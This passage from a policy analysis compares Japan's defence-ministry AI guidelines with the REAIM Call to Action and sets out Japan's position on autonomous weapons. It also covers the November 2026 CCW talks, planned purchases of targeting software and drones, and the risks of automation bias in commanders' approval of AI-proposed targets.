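The finished guidelines follow that plan. They give REAIM one sentence and the Political Declaration a table of its ten measures (its first version had twelve). The legal and policy requirements come from a paper on autonomous weapons that Japan submitted to the UN in May 2024. Several of the technical requirements closely resemble measures in the Declaration, including those on reducing bias and on testing throughout a system's life. The ministry recommends a US Defense Department toolkit to help check the technical requirements, though parts of it were clearly made for civilian problems, such as whether a model's predictions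 depend on race or gender. The ministry's slides on the guidelines don't mention REAIM. The guidelines would probably look much the same if the Hague summit had never taken place.

Press accounts of the Defense AI Vision report a general promise to follow and contribute to international discussions on military AI. They do not mention any reference to REAIM, but the full document may contain one.

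### Paragraph by paragraph

The table compares the seven checkable paragraphs of the Call to Action with the closest Japanese provisions. A match means Japan has a rule on the same subject, regardless of why the ministry wrote it.

| Paragraph | Closest Japanese provision | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6: human responsibility | Humans bear "ultimate command and responsibility" (Vision, November 2026); developers must define the operator's responsibility (guidelines, June 2025) | The implementation plan has yet to name the people responsible for priority projects |
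| 8: testing, and the risks of moving too slowly or too early | Repeated technical reviews for high-risk projects (June 2025); monitoring, re-evaluation and rollback (November 2026) | The detailed reviews do not cover ready-made purchases |
| 10: handling of data | Data inventory, common formats, access rules and protection against tampering (Basic Policy, July 2024); checks for bias (June 2025) | The inventory was still an early priority in November 2026; the Basic Policy has no rule on deleting data |
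| 12: safeguards and human oversight | Operator control and safety mechanisms (June 2025); power to supervise and intervene (November 2026) | No minimum time for an operator to decide; the level of supervision for each mission is still open |
| 13: training of personnel | Courses for users, engineers and project leaders (July 2024); training against automation bias (November 2026) | The Basic Policy encourages courses but does not make them a condition of using a system |
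| 14: exchange of good practice | Exchanges with other defence ministries (July 2024); guidelines available in English (June 2025) | No commitment to publish review results |
| 19: national frameworks, strategies and principles | Basic Policy (July 2024), guidelines (June 2025) and Vision (November 2026) | None |

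## Autonomous weapons, targeting software and drone purchases

Paragraph 6 of the Call to Action covers human responsibility, which is easy to maintain when AI translates documents or forecasts demand for spare parts but much harder when software picks targets. Japan plans to buy software that picks targets, along with large numbers of attack drones.

### Japan's position on autonomous weapons

Japan says it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. The Defense Ministry repeated this in its Defense AI Vision of November 2026, according to 日本時事新聞. In its May 2024 paper for the UN, the government also said that nobody should use a weapon that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The government called for "effective rules" rather than legally binding provisions in the same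 paper and strongly supported continuing the talks in the CCW, 日本時事新聞 also reported. This position is close to Umetsu's argument for starting with political commitments.

The pledge is narrow, mainly because it covers only weapons with no human involvement and does not specify how much involvement is enough. It mentions developing such weapons but not buying them. It is also a statement of intention, which a later government could drop without breaking any law.

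If an officer sent twenty drones to a stretch of sea for an hour with orders to attack any landing craft they recognised, the drones would select which craft to attack and when. Such drones seem to fit the description of LAWS that the CCW's expert group agreed on in September 2026, which excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing. But the officer would still choose the area, the hour and the type of target, so Japan could argue that humans are still involved and that its pledge allows the drones.

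*防衛科学技術委員会レポート（AI）* (Defense Science and Technology Board, 2026) discusses uncrewed aircraft that make "autonomous attack decisions" in coordination with a crewed fighter. The board advises the ministry, but the report, published in April 2026, is expressly not ministry policy. Japan is studying concepts for an uncrewed aircraft of this kind to accompany its next fighter. Its pledge doesn't settle whether the pilot would approve every shot or only the mission as a whole.

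The CCW experts were more specific about keeping control, listing limits on an operation's scale, duration, area and types of target, and a way to stop the weapon where feasible. For the twenty drones, reviewers could ask whether one hour is too long, or whether ferries cross that stretch of sea.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's members did not turn this work into law at their Review Conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November 2026. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". States instead told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and to report in 2028. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

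This is some progress, because the group's previous task was only to collect elements for a text, but it is far less than many states wanted. Midway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others proposed drafting a protocol within a year. The United States argued for a non-binding document, which states could update more easily and apply without waiting for ratification. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the watered-down result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

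Japan took part in the conference, but 日本時事新聞 found no Japanese statement in the published documents, so its stance there is unknown. Its May 2024 position predates both the experts' agreed elements and the American proposal. Three weeks before the conference, a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against. Japan did not join the United States, its ally, in opposing the call.

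Japan has a reasonable case for insisting on consensus, because a protocol binds only the states that join it. Russia and North Korea opposed the UN resolution and China abstained, so a treaty without them could restrict Japan's weapons but not its neighbours'. This argument is weak against a narrow ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, which Japan says it does not intend to develop, but stronger against rules for partly autonomous weapons, which Japan may well want. But requiring consensus also gives Russia a veto over the rules Japan says it wants.

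### What the ministry wants to buy

In August 2026 the ministry requested 8.9 trillion yen ($55.6 billion) for fiscal 2027, which begins in April, according to ABC News' *Japan to beef up its defense with drones, AI and missiles* (2026), an Associated Press report. The final budget will probably be much larger, because the ministry left many items unpriced until the government revises its main security documents.

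One item in the request from Japan's Ministry of Defense is a decision-support system for the Joint Operations Command, which Japan set up in March 2025 to direct operations across the services. The ministry described a system that would quickly combine and analyse data, select targets and show commanders the current situation. It wants the system soon and plans to use existing foreign technology while strengthening Japan's own. It also wants an "AI orchestrator", a platform for running several AI systems together. According to a Kyodo report relayed by Beijing Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, the ministry was studying American AI that could help commanders analyse a battle, choose targets and give orders.

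The advisory board had recommended developing and managing such software in Japan because it is central to national defence. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries has been working on command software with the SDF's Joint Staff since fiscal 2024, and the board expected it to enter service at the end of fiscal 2026. Buying abroad may be faster and gives Japan products that American units have already tried. But the 2025 review procedure does not cover finished products, so Japan's most important targeting software might not receive the country's most detailed review.

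The request also covers attack drones, drones that find targets, and research on launching long-range missiles from underwater drones. Japan's Ministry of Defense wants to use the attack drones for counterstrikes, meaning strikes on an attacker's own territory. It did not give prices for these purchases or describe how much autonomy the drones would have. The ministry had budgeted 100.1 billion yen for unmanned systems in fiscal 2026 and planned to have SHIELD, a layered coastal defence made up of such systems, in place during fiscal 2027.

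A much bigger expansion may follow. Japan Today's *Japan mulls 52,000 unmanned systems target in 5-year defense buildup*, a Kyodo report from September 2026, described a preliminary plan to acquire some 52,000 unmanned systems over five years from fiscal 2027. About 50,000 would be aircraft:

| Purpose | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Long-distance attacks on ground targets | 10,000 |
| Defence against ships | 1,300 |
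| Intelligence and surveillance | 7,500 |
| Other aircraft, with no purpose given | 31,200 |

The estimated combined cost of AI and unmanned systems was about 7 trillion yen, six times the amount in the current plan. These figures come from unnamed sources and an early draft, so they do not yet reflect a decision to buy.

They may also have changed since. In September officials expected total defence spending of 70 to 80 trillion yen over the five years. By 1 December the government was proposing nearly 60 trillion, according to a Kyodo report relayed by China News Service, a Chinese state agency. The two governing parties thought this was too little.

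The revised security documents had not appeared by 4 December. The government was then aiming to finish them on the 18th, according to Japanese reports relayed by China's state broadcaster and then by the Chinese outlet Yicai. *安保３文書 概要判明* (Shimbun Akahata, 2026) reports that an outline shown to ruling-party lawmakers in November included a promise to promote "intelligentised warfare" and mentioned Maven, an AI program that the US military uses in command and control. Akahata is the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper and opposes the plans.

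Japan's Ministry of Defense has a practical reason to want so many drones. *Transformation of Defense Capabilities* (2026), a June briefing by the ministry, calls a smaller SDF "unavoidable in the mid- to long-term". Drones also keep soldiers out of danger. But a shrinking force could not give each of 50,000 aircraft its own operator for long. One person would have to supervise many drones, and human control would shift from individual shots towards whole missions.

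### One targeting decision

Suppose an invasion fleet is approaching one of Japan's southern islands while ferries and fishing boats are still at sea. The steps below follow the advisory board's description of Lattice, a system made by the American company Anduril. Japan's system may work differently.

1. Radars, satellites and drones detect 400 vessels, and the software combines their data into a single map.
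2. Image-recognition software labels each vessel.
3. Other models estimate the enemy's intentions, rank the targets and predict whether an attack would succeed.
4. The system proposes targets to the commander.
5. The commander approves some or all of them, and the system passes the decision to the weapons.

Now suppose that 20 of the vessels are enemy ships. The software recognises 19 of them, and mistakes only 2 percent of the other 380 vessels for enemy ships. That sounds very accurate, but 2 percent of 380 is about eight. The commander gets a list of 27 targets, of which nearly a third are civilian. (These numbers are invented, and other evidence, such as a ferry's radio identification, should reduce the error.)

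If the commander has nine minutes, each target gets 20 seconds. That is enough time to notice that a picture obviously shows a ferry, but not to send a drone back for a second look or ask the coast guard. The commander also can't easily check the ranking, which comes from models that may have been trained partly on simulations.

Habit makes this worse, because after ten good lists most people will check the eleventh less carefully. The two mistakes also feel different. If the commander rejects a real warship as a target, it may fire within minutes, while a mistaken attack on a ferry may come to light only later. The commander's approval is then still required but rarely changes the outcome.

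More people could share the checking, or the software could hold back doubtful cases until a drone has looked again. The ministry could also record how long commanders spend on each proposal and how often they reject one. If a commander approves every proposal within seconds, the software may be excellent, but the ministry should check whether that is the reason.

### Keeping pace with the United States

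The ministry's wish to match the speed of American decision-making is based on its analysis of the Iran conflict, published on 4 September 2026. According to Jiji Press, the ministry found that American forces were using AI to select targets and means of attack, which had made their decisions faster and their operations much more efficient. It also found that Iran was responding with large numbers of drones. The ministry planned to reflect its conclusions in the revised security documents.

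Twelve days later, critics at a hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting might outpace people's ability to verify it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) is about American forces, but the warning applies equally to an ally trying to match their speed. If American officers can approve a shared target in one minute, a Japanese officer who wants ten will seem to be holding up the operation.

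In its Defense AI Vision, the ministry says it wants software to sort information and narrow the options so that people can decide sooner. It is not aiming for command and control "in which AI makes the judgment", 日本時事新聞 reported. The ministry also wants Japanese and American systems to work together better while Japan keeps making its own decisions. Where technically possible and reasonable, staff should be able to trace the data and processing that influenced a decision.

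This is a good answer if the software saves time before the list reaches the commander. Suppose staff used to need 40 minutes to match radar tracks with pictures, and the software needs one. The commander could use some of the 39 saved minutes to check targets, and still be faster as well as more careful than before. But the SDF could also use all 39 to fire earlier. The Vision lists both the speed and the quality of decisions as possible measures of success. Speed is far easier to measure in peacetime, so there is some danger that it will count for more.

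The speed needed also depends on the mission. A crew defending against an incoming missile may have only minutes or seconds, and its target usually has no people inside. Officers planning a strike on a fixed base can often take longer, and an error could kill many civilians. A general aim of matching American speed does not distinguish between these cases.

### The critics and the government's case

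Communist Party lawmakers have pressed the matter in parliament. On 1 December 2026 Yamazoe Taku told an upper-house committee that military AI was dangerous and called on the government to stop introducing it into SDF command, according to Akahata. In July Daimon Mikishi had objected to reports that the SDF was considering software from the American company Palantir. Akahata reported that Daimon argued this would bring the SDF into the US chain of command and lead it to break with Japan's exclusively defensive policy. Under that policy, Japan broadly uses force only after an attack and only as far as self-defence requires.

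Chinese state media make related criticisms. Global Times' *Japan's reported target of 52,000 unmanned systems raises questions* (2026) described the drone plan as a step towards "militarism" and quoted Chinese analysts who doubted that Japan could pay for it. China.com.cn, a state news portal, ran a headline about Japanese media seeing a possible breach of the defensive policy. China has an obvious interest in a weaker Japanese military and is developing advanced attack drones itself, but the cost is a fair question, and Kyodo raised it too.

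Part of the dispute over the defensive policy has little to do with AI. The Communist Party considers counterstrikes unconstitutional whether people or software pick the targets, while the government regards them as a way to deter attacks. But Japan has to judge whether an attack on it has begun before it can launch a counterstrike, and using AI for that judgment adds a serious problem. If software misclassified an exercise as the start of an invasion, and ministers believed it, Japan could strike first by mistake. The ministry replies in the Vision that people make the final judgment about an adversary's intentions. That is the right rule, but those people would still depend on what the software had selected for them, and perhaps on American data they could not check.

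Even without AI, tired people mistake ferries for warships. Good software could reduce such errors, and the United States argued before the Review Conference that appropriate use of autonomy can lower the risk to civilians. But one flaw in widely used software can cause the same mistake in hundreds of drones before anybody notices. The tests and monitoring promised in the Vision should catch some of these flaws, though perhaps not those that appear only in battle.

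The ministry's formal position is that humans bear responsibility, but several humans are involved in the sinking of a ferry. An engineer abroad trained the model, an official in Tokyo accepted it, another officer set its authority, and the commander had 20 seconds to decide. The commander could point to the ministry's approval of the software, and the official could point to the commander's decision. Unless the ministry's rules specify in advance what each of them must check, an investigator could find that everyone followed the procedure and still be unable to say who was responsible.
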